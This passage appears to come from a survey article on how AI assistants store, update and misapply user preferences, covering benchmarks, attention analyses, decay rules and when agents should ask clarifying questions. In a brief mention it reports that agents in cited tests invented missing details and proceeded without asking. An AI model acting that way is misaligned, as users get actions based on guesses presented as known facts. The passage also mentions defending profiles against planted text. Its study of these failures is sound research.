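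The full benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 users, whose histories average about 4,300 turns. Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8 percent, and ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from random guessing. Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was small (25.1 versus 27.9 percent).

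Models can score below chance because of how the researchers chose the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the conversation history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. This removed questions whose wording gave the answer away. It also favoured questions on which the most plausible-looking reply is wrong, so a model that ignores the history can do worse than random guessing. Only 9.4 percent of the candidates were kept. When the researchers required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The scores are useful for comparing models and conditions, but they don't estimate how often an assistant would satisfy a real user.

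The wrong answers give more direct evidence of reliance on old preferences. If a model's errors on changed preferences were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, the reply matching the old preference would account for 25 percent of them. Its share averaged 29.2 percent across the 25 models and was above 25 percent for every model.

That excess came mostly from the histories generated by OpenAI's o3, where the old preference accounted for 38.2 percent of errors. In those generated by the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, it accounted for 25.7 and 24.6 percent, about what an even spread would produce. Gemini's histories supply more than half of the questions. The drop in accuracy on changed preferences was more consistent, between 2.5 and 2.9 points across all three sets of histories. HorizonBench therefore gives consistent evidence that changes make the task harder,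 but weaker evidence that models tend to choose the old preference in particular.

### What one added sentence does

A model could score poorly on a six-month history because it lost track of the relevant conversations. To test this, Li and colleagues cut the histories for 200 questions down to the conversation that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. They tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on these shortened histories. In another condition, they added one sentence in which the user says that their preference changed after the event and what it is now.

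| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant material didn't help either model, but the added sentence raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. A paraphrase that avoided the words for the new preference worked almost as well, so the gain didn't come only from matching a word in the sentence to a word in the right reply. The evidence was already in the models' input, but they failed to draw the conclusion from it.

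But GPT-6 Astra still missed half the questions after the user had told it about the change. So part of its difficulty must be choosing a reply that fits a preference it knows, like the assistant in Feng and colleagues' example, which remembered a peanut allergy and still recommended peanuts. Gemini 4 Argon did much better throughout. It scored 63.5 percent on the full histories, well above Claude Opus 4.5's 52.8 percent, though on a smaller set of questions. Claude Opus 4.5's score is therefore no longer a good guide to what the best models can do.

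The last row of the table matters most for stored profiles. Each model first wrote up to 400 words of notes, with instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for the change, and then answered from the notes alone. Both models did worse this way than when they read the conversations directly. If a model misses an implied change while writing its notes, the notes will list the old preference as current, and a model that later reads only the notes won't have the event it would need to correct the error.

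### Why similarity search misses the event

Most memory systems show the model only a few passages from a long history. Li and colleagues tried several ways of choosing them. BM25, a standard search method, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval converts passages and questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds the closest matches. Each method gave the model the ten highest-ranked turns instead of the full history.

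Every model tested this way became less accurate. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1 percent with the full history, 42.8 percent with only the ten most recent turns, 42.2 percent with BM25, and about 40 percent with dense retrieval.

BM25 found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of the questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1 percent. The restaurant owner's request for confidence before a debate shares few words and little meaning with a conversation about a fire. Similarity search is good at finding where a user discussed a subject before, but when a change is implied, those passages are likely to contain the old preference.

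Adding more passages that look relevant won't fix this if none of them connects the event to the preference. *TransMem* (2026) proposes storing each change as a record of the old preference, the new one, the reason for the change and when the new preference took effect. A search for the user's taste in replies could then return the whole transition instead of an old remark. This should help with changes the system has recognised, but someone or something must first connect the fire with the user's taste in replies.

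Mem0, which extracts entries as conversations arrive, did not solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9 percent when it answered from Mem0's entries and 19.3 percent when it read the full history. The entries were about as useful to the model as the full history, but they didn't supply the missing inference.

### When the user states the change and the old value still wins

Models handle stated changes more easily, but they can still get them wrong, particularly when a user has changed their mind several times. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of explicit updates to the same fact and asked for the latest value. They use the term *stale binding* for cases where a model answers with an earlier value.

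Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered almost perfectly when a long text contained no updates. Its accuracy fell when texts of the same length contained repeated updates, so length couldn't explain the drop. Of its 333 errors, 331 were earlier values of the right fact, so the model rarely answered with a value from the wrong fact.

Larger models tolerate more updates. Given 256 earlier values, GPT-4o returned one of them on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. More recent models still failed on complicated records. The researchers wrote logs of 2,048 operations in warehouses and software releases, in which each step could move items that earlier steps had moved. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40, though nine of Opus's responses ran out of space. Both were right every time when given a summary of the final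 state. A personal profile is much simpler than such a log, so these failures don't predict how often an assistant will forget that someone has changed their diet.

The experiments on smaller models help explain why a model can answer with an old value instead of the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the current value from the internal activity of Qwen and Llama models. When the models answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of more than 80 percent, compared with 3 to 6 percent with shuffled labels. The models had kept the new information in a readable form but did not use it in their answers.

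The likely cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much weight to give each earlier part of the text. In a simplified model with one layer, the odds of choosing the current value over a single old value are

P(current) / P(old) = exp((s_c − s_o) / T),

where s_c and s_o are the attention scores of the two values and T is a constant that controls how strongly the model favours higher scores. If there are k old values, the odds of choosing the current value over any of them are

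exp(s_c / T) / [exp(s_1 / T) + … + exp(s_k / T)].

Each additional old value lowers the chance that the model picks the current one. Suppose the current value is three times as likely to be picked as any single old value. With nine old values, the odds are three to nine, so the model picks an outdated value 75 percent of the time, even though the current value has the highest score.

Real models have many layers, but measurements on Qwen fit this account. Of the attention Qwen gave to current and old values, the share going to old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Chao and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Qwen3.5 models when changes were implied. The models gave relatively more attention to the newer conversation when they answered correctly. Chao and colleagues also found little sign that the models connected the newer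 conversation with the older one before the question arrived.

Old remarks can interfere even when their wording marks them as history. When Guo and colleagues moved a reminder of a superseded preference closer to the question, keeping all the messages the same, Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old preference 36.7 percent of the time, up from 14.8 percent. GPT-4o made no such errors with the reminder in either position. For a weaker model, a profile that includes "used to be vegetarian" might therefore be riskier than one that no longer mentions the subject.

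Shifting attention from the old values to the current one corrected most of these errors in five small models, with gains between 45 and 79 percentage points, but this required knowing beforehand which value was current. Repeating that value before the question worked better for some models and worse for others. Either method could help an assistant act on a change recorded in its memory, but neither would help it infer that a broken leg affects the commute.

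Users' corrections to what they have told an assistant also accumulate over months of use. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* describes Memora, the company's own test, in which users revise and contradict earlier information across many conversations. The strongest systems scored only in the low 20s out of 100 on remembering information over three months. Some of those errors will be simple forgetting, so the score doesn't measure how often an old entry displaced a newer one.

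### Judging old entries when new evidence arrives

If old and new entries are both stored, the model has to resolve the conflict every time it answers. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, to resolve it once, when the new message arrives.

CUPMEM sorts its information about a user into ten broad areas, such as health and mobility, or routine and transport. Each area contains narrower slots, such as the current way of commuting. When the user mentions the broken leg, the system records a new limitation under health. It then uses a language model to predict which other areas the injury could affect, and collects the old entries stored there. This step is meant to find the cycling entry even though the message about the leg doesn't mention cycling.

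A language model then reviews each old entry the search found. It can keep the entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. The last option fits the broken-leg example, because the user probably isn't cycling but hasn't said how they now get to work. CUPMEM keeps stale entries as history and prevents the assistant from treating them as current. If a question assumes a stale entry is still true, CUPMEM blocks that assumption before the model answers.

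CUPMEM running on GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0 percent on STALE, compared with 8.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini alone. It answered about 90 percent of the direct questions correctly. On questions that presupposed the old fact, it scored 78 percent for same-attribute conflicts and 75 percent for knock-on conflicts, while most other systems scored close to zero.

CUPMEM scored much lower on ordinary requests, with 32 percent for same-attribute conflicts and 43 percent for knock-on ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model without any special memory, scored 71 and 55 percent on the same requests. CUPMEM may score lower here partly because it starts by identifying what a question presupposes, and a request like "suggest a commute plan" contains no claim to check, unlike a question that includes "since the user rides every day." This weakness matters because users are much more likely to make ordinary requests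 than to quiz an assistant about its memory.

STALE also can't measure how often CUPMEM retires an entry that is still true. All of STALE's questions concern beliefs that have become false, so a system that discarded entries far too readily could still do well. In Li and colleagues' surveys, more than four in five events fell below the threshold for a marked change. A fair test of a repair like CUPMEM would include many such events and penalise the system for dropping preferences that still held afterwards.

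The prototype depends on a fixed list of areas and slots, so its search may miss a preference that fits none of them. It also cost about $0.37 per scenario to run, compared with about $0.02 for LightMem. Still, since the underlying model was the same, the results suggest that much of the failure comes from not reassessing old entries.

### Maintained summaries against retrieval

Most assistants don't judge their old entries this systematically. They either keep a summary of the user or search records of past conversations. In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on practical tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. They created 56 users with more than 2,000 preferences, which agents had to infer from conversations and from logs of browsing, orders and reviews. Some preferences appeared, disappeared or changed between tasks.

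Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it could read the full history. In the second, it saw only a memory that it had written and updated as new records arrived. In the third, the system stored the records and retrieved those most similar to the current request. The researchers ran every task four times and tested 27 configurations, counting the same model with extended reasoning on and off as two.

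Maintained summaries had a higher average success rate than retrieval in 23 of the 27 configurations. But retrieval was more consistent. In 25 of the 27, agents with retrieval succeeded on all four attempts at a larger share of tasks. This may be because similarity search over fixed records tends to return the same passages each time, whereas a model can write a different summary on each run. A user who depends on an assistant to respect a dietary restriction might reasonably prefer the more consistent system.

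The strongest models did better with a user's full history than with a summary or retrieval. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 50.3 percent of the time with the full history, 45.4 percent with its own summary and 43.0 percent with retrieval. Many weaker models did better with a summary than with the full history, presumably because they had more trouble with long texts. The case for compressing a user's history into a profile may therefore weaken as models improve, although rereading the full history would still take more computation.

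These scores cover the whole task, so they include errors in using the booking tools and in applying preferences that hadn't changed. Even when the researchers gave the models the user's true preferences, Claude models averaged only 51.2 percent and DeepSeek models 52.7 percent, so keeping the profile current would not have prevented the remaining failures. The agents were also poor at recognising when they needed more information. Claude models averaged 46.0 percent on tasks that depended on known preferences, but 27.4 percent on tasks where they had to ask the user or look for missing information before acting.

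Some changes never appear in any conversation. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes an assistant that repays a friend for dinner through Venmo, using a phone number the user once supplied. Later, the number passes to a different person, and neither the user nor the system mentions it. The stored note still accurately records what the user said and perfectly matches the next request to repay that friend. Rereading old chats would not reveal the problem, so the assistant would have to look up who owns the number before sending the money.

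## When to keep an entry, revise it or ask

An agent can look up who owns a phone number before it sends money, but for most preferences, such as whether someone still likes aisle seats, the only evidence is what the user says and chooses. Some of that evidence will agree with the stored entry and some won't, so the agent needs a rule for how much disagreement should lead it to revise the entry.

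### How counting hardens an entry

The simplest rule is to count observations and go with the majority. Suppose an assistant has seen a user choose detailed answers over short ones 40 times. The user then moves into management and wants short answers from that day on. If every observation has equal weight, the assistant won't favour short answers until the 41st new observation, which takes about six weeks at one observation a day. After 400 consistent observations, it would take 401. The longer an entry has been right, the more contrary evidence it takes to change it (*hardening*), even though an old habit can end as abruptly as a new one.

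A common remedy is to multiply the weight of all old observations by a fixed factor, such as 0.9, each time a new one arrives. The latest observation then counts for 1, the one before it for 0.9, the one before that for 0.81, and so on. The 40 old observations add up to

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9³⁹ = (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 9.85.

After n contrary observations, the old preference has a weight of 9.85 × 0.9ⁿ and the new one has 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). The old preference still leads after six, by 5.24 to 4.69, but the new one leads after seven, by 5.22 to 4.71. A longer history would not delay the switch, because the total weight of the old observations cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

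| Factor applied at each observation | Contrary observations needed after 40 consistent ones | After 400 consistent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 41 | 401 |
| 0.99 | 29 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 |

Faster forgetting makes it easier for a few exceptions to overturn a correct entry. With a factor of 0.7, any two contrary observations in a row are enough. Suppose the user still prefers detailed answers, but one observation in five points the other way because they were in a hurry or asking for a colleague. Even if these exceptions are independent, runs of two or more will occur about three times in every 100 observations, and the profile will be wrong each time. Moods also tend to last. Someone with flu might ask for short answers seven times in two days, which is enough to overturn the entry even at 0.9. A lasting change and a bad week look the same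 at first, so no single factor can both adapt quickly to the first and ignore the second.

The system could try to learn the factor. Lou and Li (2025), in *Dynamic LSTM-based Memory Encoder For Long-term LLM Interactions*, store a user's preferences as a list of numbers, M, and update it by the rule

M_new = f × M_old + (1 − f) × E,

where E encodes the latest preference and f, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old memory to keep. With f fixed at 0.9, this is the same decay as above, apart from scale. Lou and Li trained a network to choose f separately for each number in the list, but its accuracy on held-out conversations stayed near 1 percent through ten rounds of training. It was a small project, so the result says little about whether a better version could work.

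It is desirable for an entry to become somewhat harder to change. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) draws on research into human memory to argue that a fact the user has confirmed many times should resist one doubtful remark but still yield to strong, reliable evidence. A plain count of the user's remarks can't do this, because it gives a joke the same weight as a considered statement.

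Ding and Wu therefore score two abilities separately. *Plasticity*, P, is a system's accuracy when it should accept an update, and *stability*, S, is its accuracy when it should keep the old value. They combine the two as 2PS / (P + S), which is zero for a system that accepts every change or none. They tested six memory systems on 56 short histories. Many could report a fact's current and previous values fairly well, but did worse on who had supplied the information and in what order it arrived, details a system needs to distinguish strong evidence from weak.

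### What happens when no entry is retired

In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, an agent that kept every entry active did well while the facts held. Once the facts reversed, it did worse than an agent with no memory, so the entries that had helped it were now hurting its performance.

An agent that replaced the old entry with the latest one did no better. In this test it recorded only successful actions, so the old entry stayed until the agent happened to find another action that worked. A personal assistant that learns only from the suggestions its user accepts could keep outdated entries for the same reason.

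Zhou and colleagues' own system estimates how reliable each entry is as (s + 1) / (s + f + 2), where s is the number of confirmations and f the number of contradictions. It retires an entry when the estimate falls below 0.3. By itself this rule would be too slow to retire well-confirmed entries, since one with 40 confirmations would need 95 contradictions to fall that low. The system therefore also retires any entry that was right in fewer than 34 percent of recent cases, once it has at least three. It made few errors after the reversal, most of them in the first few cases. Retired entries go into an archive and can return if new evidence supports them, which would help the cyclist whose leg heals.

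Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model on questions about facts that later statements had replaced. It answered 58 percent correctly when every version stayed active and 89 percent when the system retired old versions. Keeping only the latest version also scored 89 percent, so replacement may be enough when a change is stated outright. But on a much longer record, the system that retired entries answered nothing correctly, while the one that kept everything scored 35 percent. Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to how hard it is to select the right facts from a very long text.

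Erasing old material can also do harm. *AMBER* (2026) compares web-browsing agents that overwrite their notes at each step with agents that only add to them. The overwritten notes still contained a given error message five steps later in under 1 percent of runs. Agents that overwrote their notes repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to them. Both results are compatible with a system that stops using an old entry but keeps a record of it.

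### Stores that forget at several speeds

A single rate of forgetting treats a user's profession like their plans for the afternoon. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, describe a memory system that keeps stable, contextual and short-lived beliefs in separate layers. An entry's confidence after d days without confirmation is

c₀ × σ × exp(−γd),

where c₀ is its confidence when stored, σ is a learned adjustment between 0 and 1, and γ is the layer's daily decay rate. Ignoring the adjustment, confidence halves every ln 2 / γ days.

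| Layer | Example | Daily decay rate | Half-life | Confidence left after nine days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Works as an engineer | 0.01 | 69 days | 91% |
| Contextual | Wants short updates in team meetings | 0.1 | 7 days | 41% |
| Short-lived | Is looking for a restaurant tonight | 0.5 | 1.4 days | 1% |

Decay here depends on elapsed time, not the number of observations. A user might send forty messages in one afternoon and none for the next nine days. If entries decayed with each message, they would decay a great deal that afternoon and not at all during those nine days.

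The researchers chose these rates because they worked best on simulated histories in which the gaps between events never exceeded two weeks, so the rates shouldn't be taken as facts about people. When the system learned the rates instead, all three drifted toward about 0.08 and it accepted fewer genuine changes. At the stable rate, an entry for an allergy that the user mentioned once would lose more than four-fifths of its confidence in six months, although most allergies last much longer. The entry could still reach the model, because confidence makes up only a fifth of the retrieval score.

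For each new piece of evidence, CAPTURE can keep the old belief, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular scope, revise it, quarantine the new claim, or ask the user. A quarantined claim can't affect answers, and the system drops it after about two weeks unless further evidence supports it. Overwriting a stable belief takes two clear signals from the user in separate sessions, or three in one session.

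When someone who likes detailed explanations asks for brevity in team meetings, the system should narrow the old entry by keeping both preferences and recording where each applies. In simulated cases like this, CAPTURE narrowed the old entry 71 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for a simpler system that replaces any entry a new claim contradicts.

Hossain and colleagues compared several methods on 480 simulated histories. In the table below, a method accepts a genuine update if its answers follow the user's new preference. It admits a false one if sarcasm, a typo or a weak hint changes its active memory.

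| Method | Genuine updates accepted | False updates admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval that favours recent messages | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |
| Trained model with a single-layer memory | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| Replacement of contradicted entries | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Full history | 73.4% | 31.5% |
| Fixed summary | 62.8% | 25.4% |

Favouring recent messages catches slightly more genuine changes than CAPTURE but accepts more than four times as many false ones. Giving the model the full history does worse than CAPTURE on both measures.

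Most of CAPTURE's advantage seems to come from its training, since the model with a single-layer memory learned from the same labelled examples and came close on both measures. But the layers appear to help somewhat, because removing them from CAPTURE lowered its acceptance of genuine updates by 5.4 points. Most of the genuine changes it missed were ones the user had signalled indirectly, and the assistants in the previous section failed on these too. CAPTURE is also designed to stop text that outsiders plant in documents from rewriting the profile, a security problem separate from changes in the user.

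The same procedure generated the training and test histories, though a different language model wrote the test conversations. To check whether the results held for real people, the researchers had 40 participants use an assistant without long-term memory for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, participants labelled every preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to a context, or incorrect. The researchers then replayed the conversations to each memory system.

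CAPTURE's answers won 67.5 percent of comparisons with answers from a model that had no profile. Replacing contradicted entries won 63 percent, and using the full history won 56 percent. When participants rated answers from one to five without knowing which system wrote them, CAPTURE averaged 4.1 and replacement 3.8. These gains are modest, and the conditions were favourable. No participant had to deal with the consequences of CAPTURE's mistakes, and whenever it asked a question during the replay, it received the participant's stored label as a perfectly reliable answer. Participants also saw only the preferences the software had found, so they couldn't point out any it had missed.

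### When a question is worth its cost

When the stored evidence is unclear, asking the user a question can add information that reconsidering the evidence cannot. *EvoMemState* (2026) tests reconsideration by giving agents all the relevant memories and telling them to review those memories again before answering. Average accuracy fell from 50.5 to 48.9 percent.

Whether to ask depends on the chance p that an entry still holds, the loss L from acting wrongly, the burden c that a question puts on the user, and the chance e that the answer misleads the agent. For example, the user may misread the question or reply without thinking.

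Without asking, the agent's best choice is to follow the entry if p is above one half and to drop it otherwise. It is then wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so its expected loss is min(p, 1 − p) × L. If it asks and follows the answer, the user pays c for certain and the agent is wrong with probability e, for a total of c + eL. The agent should therefore ask when

min(p, 1 − p) × L > c + eL.

Hossain and colleagues prove an equivalent result with L set to 1. Dividing both sides by L gives min(p, 1 − p) > c/L + e. The left side can't exceed one half, so if c/L + e is at least one half, a question is never worth asking.

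Suppose an agent is about to book a non-refundable hotel room for $300. The profile says the user likes to stay in the city centre, and the agent is 90 percent sure this is still true. Booking without asking has an expected loss of 0.1 × $300 = $30. If a question causes the user $1 worth of lost time and irritation, and 2 percent of answers mislead the agent, asking has an expected loss of $1 + 0.02 × $300 = $7. The agent should therefore ask. It should book without asking only if it is more than about 97.7 percent sure.

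Suppose the agent is choosing a playlist, and a bad choice causes the user 50 cents' worth of annoyance. Even if the agent has no idea whether the user still likes jazz, guessing has an expected loss of 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.25. A question would cost $1.01, so the agent should play something without asking.

An assistant needs to ask fewer questions before a reversible action because L is lower. If the hotel allows free cancellation and a mistake causes only $5 worth of trouble, booking at 90 percent confidence has an expected loss of 50 cents, less than the $1.10 cost of asking. L also matters after a life event. Most events don't change the related preferences, so a user's new job is a reason to check before making a non-refundable booking but not before choosing a playlist.

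The rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but often they aren't. If an old note about a peanut allergy has only a 30 percent chance of still being true (p = 0.3), an agent that followed the more likely possibility would ignore it. But serving peanuts to someone with an allergy is far worse than leaving them out of one meal. The expected loss without asking is the smaller of (1 − p) × L_keep and p × L_drop, where L_keep is the loss from following an outdated entry and L_drop is the loss from ignoring a valid one. In the allergy example, the agent can leave out the peanuts without asking.

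The hardest quantity to estimate is p. CAPTURE asks when its probabilities are spread widely over its six options, rather than using the rule directly, and is limited to about one question in twelve interactions. This test doesn't account for the stakes, so it could ask about a playlist as readily as about a hotel. In the simulated histories, CAPTURE asked in 7.8 percent of interactions. About 79 percent of its questions were warranted, and it asked in 70 percent of the cases where it should have.

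Hossain and colleagues also measured two drawbacks of asking. Simulated users answered incorrectly 8 percent of the time, so e was 0.08, and delaying an answer by one turn lowered its usefulness by 0.094 on their scale. If that scale matched the loss in the rule, the agent should ask whenever the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds 0.08 + 0.094, or about 17 percent. They caution that they haven't shown the two scales match.

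### How often agents ask

Most models don't seem to weigh these downsides. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) traces the problem to training, which mainly teaches models to answer questions rather than to notice when they should ask one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including one in which ten models asked too rarely, and even more rarely as conversations grew longer, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

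Models differ widely in how often they ask for missing information. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives agents software operations tasks with important details left out. Anthropic's Haiku asked for them in 38 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the software around it. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent and went ahead in 83 percent.

Memory can make an agent less likely to ask when it should. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches. In one version the user agrees, and in another they change the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask in the second. Across four fairly small models and several memory systems, the best combination got both cases right only 23 percent of the time.

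Storing more of the assistant's proposals often made it more likely to act on ones the user had ignored. With the memory product Mem0, the model Qwen acted on ignored proposals 26 percent of the time. The rate rose to 53 percent when the researchers added the text of each proposal to its input. Qwen did better when they also recorded whether the user had accepted. An entry containing only "decline sales pitches" omits that the assistant suggested this and the user never replied.

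An assistant needs to ask useful questions, not just more of them. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. With no limit on questions, the models averaged 2.84 per session. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher.

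The researchers then capped the number of questions. They counted each question as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 80% |

Some questions were much more valuable than others. Those after the third added less than two points, on a 100-point scale, per unit of attention. An instruction to ask sparingly reduced the demand on attention by only 16 percent, and a firm limit worked much better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also reports that performance in software tasks often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions.

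A record of the user's earlier answers can help an agent decide which questions to ask. When the agents checked each proposed question against such a record, the demand on users' attention fell by a further 13 percent. They dropped 20 percent of the least useful questions and only 5 percent of the most useful. On shopping tasks, though, the check sometimes blocked questions that mattered, because the agent mistook options listed on a product page for things the shopper had said they wanted.

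Training may improve both when an agent asks and what it asks. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to weigh the value of asking. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in about 84 percent of all cases.

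Task completion rates can understate the benefit of asking about a preference. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise task completion by 15.4 points when the user's goal is unclear, but by only 1.2 points when a constraint is unclear. In the second case, the main gain is that the agent breaks fewer constraints. A preference such as "no early flights" usually acts as a constraint, so an agent can guess wrong and still complete the booking.

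### How users respond to questions

Users can correct a profile without being asked, but only if they notice an error. Asking them about an entry draws their attention to a possible error but also interrupts them.

Questions seem to tire people more because they are pointless than because they are long. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. The annotators usually found the conversation whose questions were less valuable more tiring. The number of words in the questions predicted their judgments little better than chance. But the annotators were only reading transcripts, so they may have judged the burden differently from someone trying to get something done.

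The best evidence from people using an assistant themselves comes from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Half received a recommendation straight away. The others first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, such as a budget.

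Participants didn't mind the questions, rating the extra effort at 2.8 on a seven-point scale. Those who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant and felt that it understood them better, but they also checked its work less.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
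| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations matched the participants' preferences better. The experiment can't separate the effect of this better match from the effect of being asked. Participants also had no money at stake in the purchases, so they may have checked less carefully than they would have at home.

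If the effect holds in real use, the rule for asking understates the cost of a question. Suppose the $300 hotel booking has a 10 percent chance of containing some other mistake that would waste the whole amount. If a question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to miss that mistake, the added expected loss is 0.13 × 0.1 × $300 = $3.90. Asking then costs $10.90 instead of $7, still well below the $30 expected loss from guessing.

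Participants accepted 60 percent of faulty recommendations when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43 percent when it was elsewhere. Someone who has just confirmed that they still want a central hotel may be less likely to notice that the hotel is over budget. An assistant that asks about one entry before a purchase should therefore also show the price, the dates and its other assumptions, and wait for approval.

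## How entries are applied where they do not belong

An entry can be accurate, current and confirmed by the user, and still lead to a bad answer. Suppose a profile correctly records that someone likes music with a strong beat, and they ask for something to help them sleep. If the assistant suggests fast dance tracks, it has applied a correct preference at the wrong time. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a problem often called *over-personalization*, the use of a stored preference where it is irrelevant, unwanted or harmful.

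Suppose a user says they like strong rhythms when exercising, and later asks for music at bedtime. Memory software often drops the scope of a remark when it saves it, so the saved entry is just "likes strong rhythms". A similarity search finds the entry because it and the request are both about music. The model then treats the entry as an instruction that always applies, and suggests music with strong rhythms.

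Similarity is a poor test of whether an entry belongs in an answer. When Feng, Gan and colleagues used it to sort preferences into those an assistant should ignore, may use or must follow, it was right 36 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems kept returning entries even when a question was unrelated to anything the user had discussed. Models then gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaked system prompts suggest the major assistants usually give the model a fixed list of memories at the start of each conversation instead of searching for entries.

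### Whether a preference fits the request

Feng, Gan and colleagues built a test called RPEval from short everyday requests, each paired with a stored preference. If a user asks where to eat on holiday, the assistant should ignore their habit of eating fast food on workdays, because it is irrelevant. A taste for spicy food may shape some of the suggestions, though general advice would also be fine. If the user is vegetarian, every suggestion must respect that.

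A language model wrote the 8,255 such pairs in the full collection, and people checked the 953 in the test set. The table shows how often people and models picked the right label. The models were instructed to consider whether each preference applied.

| | Should ignore | May use | Must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
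| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

All four models were much worse than people at ignoring a preference that did not apply. The paper argues that more capable models are the worst at this, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest, had the lowest score. The task was much harder with several preferences to judge. People labelled all of them correctly for 73 percent of requests, while no model got above 6 percent.

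The researchers also sorted the mistakes in the models' written answers into five types:

- A *filter bubble* restricts the answer to things that match a preference when the user would have welcomed other options.
- *Redundant information* mixes general and personalized suggestions when the user wanted only one kind.
- *Under-personalization* leaves out a preference that mattered.
- *Low feasibility* means that the preference produced impractical advice, such as the dance music at bedtime.
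- *Verbose generation* pads the answer, often by repeating the user's preferences back to them.

Filter bubbles and redundant information were common, and under-personalization was rare. Some of these judgments are matters of taste, and even the human annotators disagreed with the official label on about one in seven of the preferences that were meant to be ignored.

Feng, Gan and colleagues' proposed remedy, RP-Reasoner, considers how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference applied. In symbols,

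P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m),

where q is the request, m is the stored preferences and i is a possible intention, such as wanting a preference ignored. P(i | m) is how likely someone with these preferences is to have that intention, and P(q | i, m) is how likely they would then be to use these words. Someone who wanted a pounding beat at bedtime would probably have asked for it, so a plain request for sleep music is evidence that they don't. The language model ranks the possible intentions by each of the two terms, and the method picks the one with the best combined rank.

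With this method, GPT-4.1 correctly ignored 70 percent of irrelevant preferences, up from 26 percent with an ordinary prompt. Its score on preferences it had to follow fell slightly, from 92 to 90 percent. In cases where a large commercial assistant had failed, the method handled every preference correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for an ordinary prompt. Simply reminding the model to check whether each memory was relevant lowered the figure to 13 percent.

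### Unrelated questions and other areas of life

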